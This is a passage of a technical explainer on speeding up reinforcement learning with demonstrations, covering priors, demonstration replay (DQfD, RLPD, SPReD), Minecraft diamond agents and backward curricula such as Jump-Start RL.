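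These results provide little evidence about rare rewards, because the robots received a reward at every step for matching the demonstrated pose and the commanded speed. APEX also estimates the value of style and of task performance separately, so the fading prior may not account for the whole gain. Still, on a simulated humanoid, adding the demonstrated joint angles as a prior early in training helped the agent learn a cartwheel and a spin kick, even though replaying those angles alone reproduced neither.

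### When the prior is too sure of itself

The cost of leaving a prior also depends on how certain the prior is. Suppose the prior and the policy are both bell curves, with means μ₀ and μ and standard deviations σ₀ and σ. With the policy first, the KL divergence is

log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − 1/2.

If the two means are 0.5 apart, the distance between them adds 0.5 to the divergence when σ₀ is 0.5, and 50 when σ₀ is 0.05. Rudner and colleagues show that the size of the pull on the agent's action is α × |a − μ₀| / σ₀², which is inversely proportional to the prior's variance. The tenfold drop in σ₀ therefore makes the pull a hundred times stronger.

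A strong pull toward the prior is useful where the prior's low variance is justified. But Rudner and colleagues found that cloned neural networks have the lowest variance where they have the least information. Cloning trains a network to predict the expert's actions in recorded states and doesn't constrain its variance elsewhere. In a task where a simulated robot hand opens a door, the variance was small along the expert's path and dropped almost to zero away from it. It also kept falling as cloning continued.

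As a result, an agent that leaves the states the expert visited is penalized heavily for disagreeing with the prior, which is little more than a guess there. This hinders exploration, which takes the agent to new states where it needs the freedom to try other actions.

Rudner and colleagues tested whether small variances were the cause by fixing a prior's average actions, which earned 60% of the best possible return, and changing only the variance. As they lowered it from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalties and the policy updates grew enormously, and learning slowed or collapsed. Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem, because the prior also needs to become less certain as the agent moves away from the demonstrations. Combining several networks did not fully solve it either.

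They solved this by replacing the network with a *Gaussian process*, which predicts an action by comparing the current state with the recorded ones. Near the demonstrations, its predictions stay close to the expert's actions and have a small variance, which grows further away. The penalty therefore keeps the agent close to the expert's behaviour in states like those demonstrated and leaves it free to explore elsewhere.

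With 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success, an agent using this prior opened the door 90% of the time after 100,000 steps of practice. The best earlier method needed four times as many steps. Another comparison on the same task used priors with the same average actions but different variances. Those average actions succeeded about 80% of the time on their own. The trained agent reached nearly 100% with variances from the Gaussian process, but never got past 20% with variances from neural networks. So penalizing the agent for departing from a good but overconfident prior left it far worse than if it had simply followed the prior.

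On a simulated running task, a Gaussian process built from one demonstration worked as well as one built from 15. The method slows down as the data grow, and with 15,000 recorded steps, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. The method also depends on a sensible way to compare states, and Rudner and colleagues leave camera images to future work.

### The prior proposes, the Q-values choose

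A KL penalty requires the prior's probability for each action, which a diffusion model does not readily provide. Several methods therefore use the prior only to suggest actions.

*Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses two separate policies, one cloned from demonstrations and one learned from reward. In each state, both propose an action, and the robot carries out the one with the higher Q-value. The cloned policy can guide the robot until the learned policy finds better actions, and the learned policy is not trained to stay close to the cloned one.

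The same choice also speeds up the learning of Q-values. Algorithms of this kind update an action's Q-value using the reward that follows plus the Q-value of the next action. If the learner's next action has a Q-value of 0.1 and the clone's has 0.4, the method uses 0.4 because it assumes the robot will take the better of the two. An action that leads to a state from which the clone can finish the task therefore gets credit before the learner can finish it alone.

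Early Q-values are often wrong, so an agent that always takes the action with the higher Q-value could stop trying a good action because of one bad estimate. The method therefore has a softer version that picks between the two proposals at random, favouring the one with the higher Q-value. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents this as a way to keep the Q-values from settling on a local optimum.

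According to *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the original method achieved 85% to 100% success on real robot tasks with 10 to 50 demonstrations and a poor cloned policy. The paper extends that method to teams of robots, using a cloning method that needs only one human demonstrator for the whole team. It notes a practical drawback, which is that the robot has to keep the clone and the Q-function after training because it still chooses between the two proposals.

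Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EXPO*, adapt the idea to diffusion policies. Training such a policy directly on Q-values is unstable, because the learning signal has to pass back through every step of noise removal. Dong and colleagues train it only by imitation and add a small second network that adjusts its actions. At each step, the agent

1. draws several actions from the diffusion policy,
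2. makes an adjusted copy of each one, which the second network has trained to have a higher Q-value, and
3. takes whichever original or copy has the highest Q-value.

The designer limits the size of each adjustment, from 0.05 for fine corrections to 0.7 for wider exploration. In the earlier example of a robot arm passing a post, the safe actions lay near −1 and +1, and anything between −0.5 and 0.5 hit the post. If the diffusion policy produces actions on both sides, the agent can use the Q-values to pick the better one and the adjustment to refine it. If the policy produces only −1, even an adjustment of 0.7 reaches only −0.3, which hits the post. The method therefore still needs a prior that covers both routes.

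The number of actions drawn from the prior also matters. If the prior gives the better of two actions a probability of 0.1, eight draws include it at least once 57% of the time, and 32 draws include it 97% of the time. Drawing more actions has a similar effect to lowering α if the Q-values are accurate.

On 12 simulated tasks with sparse rewards, Dong and colleagues' method needed up to two to three times less experience on average than earlier methods. Both additions to plain imitation mattered. Without the adjustments, an agent learning to spin a pen settled at a much lower success rate. On two robot-arm tasks, the agent also learned less well when it chose the best of many actions while acting but used a single random one to update its Q-values.

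The method did worse than an established alternative at moving a ball with a robot hand, where the demonstrations were too narrow to train a useful clone. On another task, the agent's final success closely tracked how well a clone trained on the same data performed. Dong and colleagues largely removed this dependence by choosing among the suggestions more randomly and rewarding varied actions. The agent then became nearly perfect, even when a clone trained on the same data succeeded less than 10% of the time. The method also needs a lot of computation because the agent must sample many actions for every training example.

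The diffusion policy also keeps learning during practice by imitating the actions in the agent's growing record of experience. *OGPO* (2026) describes a later variant that changes this step to use a separate store of successful attempts.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is the best-known test of whether agents need human data to explore. Players start with nothing in a randomly generated world. To mine a diamond, they have to collect wood, craft a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, use a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, smelt the ore in a furnace, and craft an iron pickaxe. They can then craft a diamond pickaxe from three diamonds and two sticks. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get their first diamond.

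Baker and colleagues' agent played using a mouse and keyboard, choosing an action 20 times a second. Just collecting a log takes about 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacked at random half the time would have a (1/2)^60 chance of making 60 attacks in a row.

The researchers started with about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing Minecraft. The videos did not show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid people to play while software recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers actions from video. This model labelled the online videos, and a policy learned to predict the labels. The researchers then trained the policy further in the same way on videos of the early game. Finally, the agent practised for 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, with rewards for 15 kinds of item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

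The researchers compared four ways of running this last stage:

| Starting policy | KL penalty | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost no reward, and no reliable way to collect logs |
| Cloned from all the videos | Yes | Everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, but not smelting |
| Cloned again on early-game videos | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, with no progress after 100,000 episodes |
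| Cloned again on early-game videos | Yes | Iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |

The last two rows show how much the penalty mattered. Both agents began with the same human knowledge, but the one without a penalty seems to have lost it. Baker and colleagues suggest that as this agent practised chopping wood, the updates to its network erased skills it would need later, such as making a pickaxe, before those skills could earn any reward. The penalty preserved them until the agent could use them to earn reward. The researchers also tried five learning rates for the agent without a penalty and kept the best, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation.

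The second row shows the limits of the penalty. This agent never learned to smelt iron, and Baker and colleagues think the reason is that its prior gave the necessary actions too low a probability, even when the agent had all the materials. They ran each version only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gaps between the versions are large. Human players with the same goal and time limit made a diamond pickaxe in 12% of episodes.

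*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) showed that an agent could find diamonds without human recordings. The algorithm, DreamerV3, learns a model that predicts the results of the agent's actions, then trains the agent's policy on imagined play inside that model. The agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in all ten training runs. By the end of training, agents found a diamond in 0.4% of episodes.

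However, DreamerV3 had an easier version of the game. It crafted items with single commands instead of dragging them around a menu. Hafner and colleagues also used a simpler rule for breaking blocks, because an agent that acts partly at random struggles to hold a key down long enough. People had also chosen 12 milestones leading up to the diamond, and the agent earned a point for each.

Dreamer 4, the 2025 successor by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, instead used human recordings and no practice in the game. It learned a model of Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, then practised inside that model with a KL penalty that kept it close to a cloned policy. The penalty may be especially useful here because the model was trained only on human play and may make wrong predictions when an agent does something unusual. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 test games and found a diamond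 in 0.7%, or about seven games. Cloning alone did worse, and the gap was wider for harder items.

| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 70,000 hours of video, plus 1,962 hours with recorded actions | None | 2,541 hours with recorded actions |
| Practice in the real game | 14 billion frames | 100 million steps | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified crafting and block breaking | Mouse and keyboard |
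| Help with the route | Rewards for 15 items | Rewards for 12 items | Rewards for 20 subtasks, and a list of which to do next |
| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The agents worked under different conditions, so the success rates in the last row are not a ranking. VPT's agent, for example, had about 140 times as much practice as DreamerV3's, but less time per episode and harder controls.

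DreamerV3 shows that an agent can reach a diamond without copying people if it has simpler controls and a reward for each stage. VPT's algorithm failed to do so from a random start with a mouse and keyboard, but this doesn't show that human data is necessary, because DreamerV3 also used a different and more efficient algorithm. Dreamer 4 shows that recordings can replace practice in the game, which matters for robots that could break something while learning. None of these experiments tested an agent like DreamerV3 with VPT's controls and no human recordings. All three agents also received rewards for intermediate steps, so they don't show whether an agent could find a diamond if only the diamond earned a reward.

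## What happens when demonstrations are mixed into the agent's own experience?

An action prior reduces the demonstrations to a set of probabilities. Another option is to keep the full demonstrations and train on them alongside the agent's own attempts. The agent can then learn from the expert's successes before it has had any of its own.

### How one success spreads backwards

This requires an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. Such algorithms usually store experience in a *replay buffer*, a large collection of single steps that each record a state, the action, the reward and the next state. The algorithm repeatedly draws a random batch of these steps and uses them to update its Q-values. The update is the same whether the agent or a person took the action, so the designer can add demonstrations to the buffer.

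The classic off-policy algorithm is Q-learning. For each entry, it moves the Q-value of the recorded action towards

reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state),

where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards worth less.

Suppose a building has only four rooms in a row, with the treasure behind the right door of the last one. All Q-values start at zero, the agent has never moved, and the buffer holds one recording of a person finding the treasure. With γ = 0.9, the algorithm goes through the recording from start to finish several times, replacing each Q-value with its new target. The table shows the Q-value of the door the person took in each room.

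| Pass | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first pass, only the last door gains value, because only that step earned a reward. Each further pass carries the value back one room. After four passes, the right door has the highest Q-value in every room, and the agent can walk straight to the treasure on its first attempt.

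In the twenty-room building, the same process takes 20 passes. If the agent then acts at random 10% of the time, it picks the right door with probability 0.925 in each room and finds the treasure in about one rollout in five. This building never changes, but in most real tasks the starting position varies, and a single recording covers only a small share of the states the agent will meet.

*Fill in the Blanks* sets Q-values directly, without repeated update passes. In a successful demonstration of T steps, the action at step t gets a Q-value of γ^(T−t). The experiments used icy grid mazes with holes, one demonstration, and an agent that acted at random 20% of the time. Without the demonstration, about 75% of the agent's moves were wrong. With it, the share fell to 59% in the easy maze, 26% in the medium one and 38% in the hard one.

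In a 100-step task, the first action gets a value of about 0.37 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, but only 0.006 when γ is 0.95. A neural network's initial errors can easily hide a value that small.

### Actions that nobody tried

In the four-room example, every door that the person did not take kept a Q-value of zero. A neural network instead outputs some value for every action, including those that appear in no recording, and some of these values will be too high. If the network gives a wrong door in room 4 a value of 1.5, the update for room 3 uses 1.5 instead of 1, and the error spreads backwards just as the true reward would. An agent that is already acting can discover the error by trying the door, but an agent still training on recordings can't.

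Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, added a penalty to deal with this. Their algorithm, DQfD, computes

max over actions a of [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, expert's action),

where the margin is 0 for the expert's action and 0.8 for every other. If the expert's action has a value of 0.5 and the best alternative has 0.4, the penalty is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. It disappears only when every alternative is at least 0.8 below the expert's action. DQfD works as follows:

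1. Before the agent plays, the network trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates. These combine the margin penalty with ordinary Q-learning and a version that adds up ten steps of reward at once, which carries value back faster.
2. The agent then plays and adds its own steps to the buffer. When the buffer is full, new steps replace the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations.
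3. The algorithm draws entries more often if their Q-values were recently far from the target, and gives demonstrations a further boost.
4. The margin penalty continues to apply to the demonstrations but not to the agent's own steps.

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using three to twelve recorded plays of each. On 41 of the games, it scored higher in the first million steps than a similar algorithm trained without demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQfD reached 4,740 points, a record at the time. Mhammedi and Cohan's search has since scored far higher without demonstrations.

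Hester and colleagues tried two earlier methods that put the recordings in the buffer without adding a margin penalty, and both did much worse than DQfD on the two games they compared. On the hardest games, DQfD drew demonstrations increasingly often as training went on. Hester and colleagues suggest that later parts of the recordings became useful as the agent reached new screens.

### Copying only where the expert looks better

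A robot's movements are continuous, so DQfD's comparison of every possible action is impractical. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, used a policy network that proposes a movement and a Q-function that rates it. Each update used 1,024 steps from the agent's experience and 128 from the demonstrations. On the demonstrations, the policy also received a penalty for differing from the expert:

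(policy's action − expert's action)², but only if Q(s, expert's action) > Q(s, policy's action).

The condition, known as the *Q-filter*, removes the penalty in any state where the Q-function rates the policy's own action at least as highly as the expert's. Without the filter, the penalty would keep pulling the policy towards the expert's actions even after the policy had found better ones.

Nair and colleagues used up to 100 demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, to teach a simulated arm to stack blocks. The agent received a reward only when every block was in place. It stored each attempt a second time with the final positions of the blocks as the goal, so a failed attempt could count as a success at a different task. The method stacked three blocks 99% of the time, compared with 1% for cloning and 0% for the same algorithm without demonstrations. It stacked four blocks only 1% of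 the time. Rewarding the agent for each block in place raised this to 91%, though that figure comes from just two training runs.

The imitation penalty was essential on the longer tasks. Without it, an agent learning to stack four blocks added one block and stopped, even though the demonstrations were still in its buffer. Nair and colleagues explain that adding another block risked knocking over the ones already in place.

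### Half old data, half new

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, asked whether an agent could learn from recordings with no imitation penalty and no training beforehand. Their method, RLPD, makes three main changes to a standard off-policy algorithm:

- Half of every training batch comes from the recordings and half from the agent's own experience. If 1,000 recorded steps shared a buffer with 99,000 of the agent's own, a random batch would contain only 1% recordings.
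- The Q-network rescales its internal signals to a fixed size before the last layer. A Q-value then can't exceed the size of that layer's weights, which limits how far the network can overestimate untried actions.
- The agent trains a group of Q-functions, ten by default, and can make many updates for each step it takes, so value spreads backwards sooner.

RLPD was the first method to solve all six mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot had to find a fixed goal, and it used less than a third of the steps allowed to earlier methods. On three robot-hand tasks, it beat earlier methods even when Ball and colleagues cut the data from 500 recordings to 22 human demonstrations. With only those 22 demonstrations, it made no progress on any of the three tasks without the rescaling.

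The equal split has had a mixed record since. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, adopted RLPD as its core algorithm. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises RLPD for drawing recorded steps at random, regardless of how useful they are. *Fill in the Blanks* found that an equal split helped little when a simulated lander and a running robot received rewards only for success. In a 20-step recording of such a task, 19 steps have a reward of zero, so most of the recorded half of the batch carries no direct sign of success.

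*Fill in the Blanks* also draws one batch from each source, but it trains the Q-values of recorded actions on their full discounted return instead of the single-step reward. To limit overestimates, the network sorts Q-values into a fixed set of ranges between the lowest and highest possible returns. The method learned both tasks from ten demonstrations, and could do so from one. The tasks were simple and had three training runs each, so the results do not show whether the method would beat RLPD on harder tasks.

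### Recordings without rewards

People often have recordings of a robot doing other tasks in the same place. These show how to get around, but not where the new task's reward is. Labelling every recorded step with a reward of zero would train the agent to expect no reward along those routes.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, give these steps optimistic labels instead. In their method, ExPLORe, each recorded step gets

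predicted reward + novelty.

The reward prediction comes from a network trained on the rewards the agent has received so far. For the novelty term, the method trains another network to predict the output of a network with random, fixed weights on the steps the agent has taken. Its predictions are poor for unfamiliar steps, so the size of the error measures novelty. The agent then trains on both the labelled recordings and its own experience, using RLPD.

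Suppose a recording shows someone walking down a corridor that the agent has never entered. ExPLORe gives the far end a high reward label, and Q-learning passes that value back along the corridor to the agent's current position, so the agent heads down it. If the agent finds nothing there, the label falls and it tries somewhere else. An ordinary novelty bonus applies only to states the agent has already reached, whereas ExPLORe can draw the agent towards places it has seen only in recordings. However, it doesn't reward the agent for finding new states that aren't in any recording.

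On the maze and robot-hand tasks, ExPLORe nearly matched RLPD with the true rewards. Labels without the novelty term did poorly on the mazes but were competitive on the hand tasks, probably because Li and colleagues had to restart the reward network periodically, which also made the agent explore. ExPLORe fell further behind on tasks with camera images, such as opening a drawer and then taking out a ball. The recordings for these tasks showed each stage separately, never the whole task.

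Li and colleagues also tested ExPLORe with incomplete recordings for one large maze. When they kept only a random 1% of the steps, ExPLORe still largely matched the version with true rewards. When they removed every step that moved up or right, towards the goal, ExPLORe still performed well, while RLPD with true rewards failed. But when they removed the steps around the goal, ExPLORe never succeeded, because nothing encouraged the agent to explore beyond the recordings. Adding a novelty bonus to the agent's own experience fixed this.

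### Losing a good start

RLPD starts with an untrained policy, even when the demonstrations are good enough to train a strong one. Nair and colleagues found that when they started with a policy cloned from demonstrations, further training destroyed it almost immediately.

In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the Q-function. Suppose the cloned policy takes the correct door, but an untrained Q-function gives a wrong door the highest value. The first updates then push the policy towards that door. By the time the Q-function has improved, the policy has lost what it learned from the expert. Many algorithms need hundreds of thousands of steps to match the clone's performance again.

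Their method trains the Q-function on the demonstrations before the agent acts, so that it roughly agrees with the policy from the start. A KL penalty then keeps the policy near the clone while the policy and Q-function improve. They designed the policy network to spread its probability widely in states far from the demonstrations. This serves the same purpose as Rudner and colleagues' Gaussian process, without the same slowdown as the dataset grows. Half of each batch still comes from the demonstrations.

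Palenicek and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards, mostly with 200 expert demonstrations each. Performance rarely dropped much when practice began. In a task of picking up and placing a can, the best alternatives needed about a million more steps to reach the same level. On two of the hardest tasks, no other reinforcement learning method they tested succeeded at all, though on one of these, stacking three blocks, their method improved on the clone by only 10%.

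Without the KL penalty, the agent completely lost the clone's skill on six of the 11 tasks and did not recover. On the other five, the clone was already weak and the penalty was unnecessary. Where the clone succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time, the full method did little better than mixing demonstrations into the buffer. So most of the gain comes from preserving the skill of a clone that is already good.

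### Do imperfect demonstrations hold the agent back?

Experts make mistakes, and an agent that copies an expert may never do better than the expert. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations* that once an agent outperforms a mediocre expert, any method that keeps pulling it back toward the expert's behavior makes it too conservative.

This is less of a problem for methods that only replay the recordings. Q-learning uses them to learn where actions lead, and can combine the good parts of several poor attempts. The maze recordings that Ball and colleagues used were all suboptimal, yet RLPD solved every maze. A slow success also underestimates the value that the agent can reach. With γ = 0.99, the first action has a value of 0.68 in a recording that takes 40 steps and 0.83 on a 20-step route, so the agent will prefer the shorter route once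 it finds it. In *Fill in the Blanks*, inefficient but successful demonstrations slowed learning on one task and slightly lowered the final result on the other, but the agent still solved both.

Too much mediocre data can still crowd out the agent's own experience. When Ball and colleagues put a large amount of it into a single shared buffer, a simulated running robot improved quickly at first but later performed worse than an agent trained without the data. The equal split removed this disadvantage.

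The objection is stronger against methods that copy the expert's actions. Nair and colleagues argue that DQfD's margin penalty can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator, because it also lowers the value of better actions. But the penalty does not always prevent improvement, since DQfD beat its best demonstration in 14 of the 42 games. Palenicek and colleagues found that when the clone was weak, a strong KL penalty made learning level off too early.

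The Q-filter is supposed to solve this, but it relies on Q-values, which are least accurate early in training. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) compared it with an imitation penalty that fades over time, and the Q-filter did worse in every test. The paper suggests that early errors in the Q-values weakened the expert's guidance, and that the filter switched that guidance on and off too abruptly.

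Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, replace the switch with a weight between 0 and 1. Their method, SPReD, trains ten Q-functions and treats the spread of their estimates as a measure of uncertainty. In one version, the weight is the probability that the expert's action is better:

Φ( (Q_expert − Q_policy) / √(σ²_expert + σ²_policy) ),

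where each Q is the average of the ten estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose the expert's action averages 0.50 and the policy's 0.45. The Q-filter applies the full imitation penalty. If both standard deviations are 0.1, SPReD gives it a weight of 0.64, and if they are 0.01, almost 1. If the averages were the other way round, the Q-filter would drop the penalty entirely, while SPReD would give it a weight of 0.36 in the uncertain case.

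A second version bases the weight on how much better the expert's action seems. It equals exp(A/β) − 1, clipped to between 0 and 1, where A is the difference between the two averages and β grows with the spread of the estimates. The weight is zero whenever the expert's action looks no better than the policy's.

Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on eight simulated robot tasks, using 1,000 demonstrations for stacking three blocks and 100 for each other task. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs, after a million steps, or ten million for stacking. In the table, SPReD refers to the second version.

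| Task | No demonstrations | Q-filter | Q-filter, ten Q-functions | RLPD | SPReD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 30 | 79 | 88 | 97 | 98 |
| Slide a puck | 4 | 7 | 10 | 16 | 24 |
| Pick up and place a block | 8 | 61 | 69 | 64 | 89 |
| Stack two blocks | 1 | 5 | 14 | 6 | 92 |
| Stack three blocks | 0 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 38 |
| Turn a block in the hand | 7 | 76 | 86 | 2 | 83 |
| Turn an egg in the hand | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
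| Turn a pen in the hand | 0 | 21 | 26 | 0 | 29 |

Using ten Q-functions with the ordinary filter gave only a small part of the improvement on stacking two blocks, so most of the gain came from the smooth weight. RLPD's poor results on that task and on the hand tasks suggest that replay without imitation is sometimes not enough.

However, the stacking demonstrations all succeeded, so the largest gains in the table are little evidence of how the methods handle imperfect experts. Zhu and colleagues tested this separately on picking up and placing a block, giving the agent one expert demonstration and 99 recordings of random movement. The Q-filter did worse than an agent with no demonstrations, so it was copying actions it should have rejected. Both versions of SPReD still learned well. On the tasks that needed the most dexterity, though, Zhu and colleagues saw signs that the demonstrations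 could slow later learning even with the smooth weight.

Yang and colleagues use a KL penalty to keep the agent close to a model of the expert, but they let that model improve and shrink the penalty over time. The model starts by imitating the demonstrations, then increasingly imitates the agent's own behaviour as the agent gets better. In simulated walking, football and drone flight with sparse rewards, the method outperformed several alternatives, and the number and quality of the demonstrations had little effect on its results.

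## Can the agent start from places the expert reached?

Demonstrations record the states the expert passed through as well as the actions the expert took. In a simulator or video game, the designer can often place the agent in one of those states. Near the end of a successful demonstration, the agent needs only a few correct actions to reach the reward. A *backward curriculum* starts the agent there, lets it learn the last steps, and then moves the starting point earlier in the demonstration.

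### Eighty attempts instead of a trillion

Suppose we have a recording of one walk to the treasure in the twenty-room building. The agent starts in room 20 and picks doors at random. It finds the treasure after four attempts on average and remembers which door it used. It then starts in room 19. Because it already knows what to do in room 20, it again needs only about four attempts. Over 20 rooms, this takes about 20 × 4 = 80 attempts, compared with 4^20, or about 10^12, if the agent always started from the entrance.

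The early attempts are also short. An attempt from room 20 goes through one door and an attempt from the entrance goes through 20, so the agent goes through 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 840 doors. The number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of rooms, and the number of steps grows with the square of the number of rooms.

This calculation assumes that the designer can put the agent in any recorded room, that the building never changes, that one success is enough to learn a door, and that the agent never forgets it. It also assumes that the agent stops exploring in rooms it has mastered. If it still acts at random 10% of the time there, the total rises from 80 attempts to about 185. With 100 rooms, the same randomness raises the total from 400 to about 120,000.

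The agent could also start each attempt in a random recorded room. It would still learn roughly backwards from the treasure, because at first it rarely succeeds except from nearby rooms. Only one attempt in 20 would start in the room it needs to learn next, so the average total could be as high as 1,600 attempts. That is 20 times as many as the ordered version needs, but still far fewer than starting at the entrance would take.

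### One demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) used a backward curriculum on a game where random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They recorded one playthrough of about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. Each training attempt started from a game state saved in this recording. When at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the recording's score for the rest of the game, the program moved the starting point earlier.

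The agent received no reward for copying the recorded actions and learned only from the game score. After two weeks on 128 graphics processors, it scored 74,500 points, a record at the time, compared with 71,500 in the recording. The agent collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers had not known about.

The resulting policy was fragile, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time. Salimans and Chen also struggled to set the amount of randomness during training. With too much, the agent made too many mistakes to match the recording over a long stretch of play, and with too little, it stopped discovering alternatives. They found no settings that worked for the full curriculum on two other Atari games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration*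 (2018), a blog post about the same work, adds that some runs failed on *Montezuma's Revenge* too.

Later that year, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that returns to promising states the agent has found by itself. Mhammedi and Cohan's search, which also restores saved states, has since scored far higher without demonstrations. Being able to restore saved states therefore seems to have mattered more in this game than having a human recording.

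### From one starting point to many

A robot rarely finds an object in the same place twice, so it also has to learn to succeed from positions that the demonstration does not show. *FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) adds a forward stage to the backward curriculum. Once the agent can complete the task from the start of a demonstration, this stage varies the initial positions. It prioritizes positions from which the agent succeeds sometimes, but less than 75% of the time. It also samples extra positions near the demonstrated one, where the agent is more likely to succeed.

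Choi and colleagues tested this on 14 simulated robot tasks that gave a reward only for success. With one demonstration per task, the average success rate approached 100% within an hour. None of the comparison methods matched this result, including a version of RLPD adapted to the same fast simulator. The method worked about as well with only the recorded states, so it can also use recordings whose actions are missing or unsuitable for the robot.

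The order of the starting points can matter more than it does in the twenty-room building. *Gen2Dex* (2026) takes its demonstrations from computer-generated videos of hands manipulating objects. With a backward curriculum, the agent solved nine of ten tasks, compared with five when it started from random moments in the demonstration and two when it always started at the beginning. The starting states also have to be physically possible. The raw states from the videos were often unstable in the simulator, and the agent solved no tasks when it used them, even with the backward curriculum.

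### A guide that hands over earlier and earlier

A physical robot cannot jump to a saved state, although a language model can do something similar by continuing from the opening part of a correct solution. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, instead use an existing policy to bring the agent to useful states. This *guide policy* can come from cloning, earlier reinforcement learning or hand-written rules. Training works as follows:

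1. The guide acts for the first h steps of each episode. At first, h is about the number of steps the guide needs to finish the task.
2. The learner takes over and acts until the episode ends.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the learner.
4. When the guide and learner together perform well enough, the program reduces h and repeats the process, until the learner acts alone from the start.

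Uchendu and colleagues compare how many attempts an agent theoretically needs to learn with and without a guide. Their lower bound uses a *combination lock*, which is like a building with H rooms and two doors per room, where a wrong door leads to a corridor with no way back. As with the boat and the chest, an ε-greedy agent whose Q-values start at zero needs about 2^H attempts on average. Optimism about untried actions avoids this exponential growth but is hard to build into neural networks.

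For the upper bound, they analyse a simplified version that learns one step at a time, starting with the last. The guide acts up to that step, the learner tries out actions there, and the part of the policy it has already learned finishes the episode. With S states, A actions and T attempts in total, ε-greedy exploration produces a policy whose average return is below the best possible by at most a constant times

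C × H^(7/3) × (S × A / T)^(1/3).

For a fixed C, the number of attempts needed therefore grows with a power of H instead of exponentially. The number C describes how well the guide covers the states that matter. For every state s and step h, it must satisfy

(chance that the best policy is in s at step h) / (chance that the guide is in s at step h) ≤ C.

The guide has to reach the right states, but it doesn't have to act well in them. For example, a guide that always walks to the last room of the twenty-room building and then takes a wrong door has a C of 1, even though it never earns a reward.

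But this condition can be hard to meet on long tasks. A guide that picks the right door 80% of the time reaches the last of 20 rooms in only 1.4% of attempts, so C is about 69. With 100 rooms, C is about 4 billion, and the exploration needed again grows exponentially with the number of rooms. If the guide is right 99% of the time, C is only 2.7 even with 100 rooms.

The bound is also very loose. With C = 1, one state per step and the unknown constant set to 1, it allows about 40 billion attempts to get within 0.5 of the best return in the twenty-room building, where 80 are enough. It is more useful for comparing how the number of attempts grows with the number of rooms. Doubling the rooms multiplies the bound by 128, but squares the number of attempts that random guessing needs.

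*Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) considers a series of gradually changing tasks. It proves that starting some attempts from states that the previous task's policy visits reduces the bound on the training needed from exponential to polynomial in the number of states. The proof assumes that consecutive tasks have very similar rewards and that training on the first task starts from a near-optimal policy.

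Uchendu and colleagues tested their method in simulation, with guides trained on recorded data. The table compares it with the same learning algorithms given the recordings but no guide policy. In the last column, the program chose the handover point at random in each episode. The grasping results are success rates in per cent, and the others are scores on a similar scale.

| Task | Recorded data | No guide | Guide, gradually earlier handover | Guide, random handover |
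|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 10,000 steps | 0.1 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| Medium maze | 100,000 steps | 32.8 | 86.7 | 56.2 |
| Medium maze | 1 million steps | 92.8 | 91.1 | 87.8 |
| Large maze | 100,000 steps | 2.6 | 36.3 | 17.7 |
| Opening a door with a robot hand | 100,000 steps | 50.2 | 28.5 | 24.3 |
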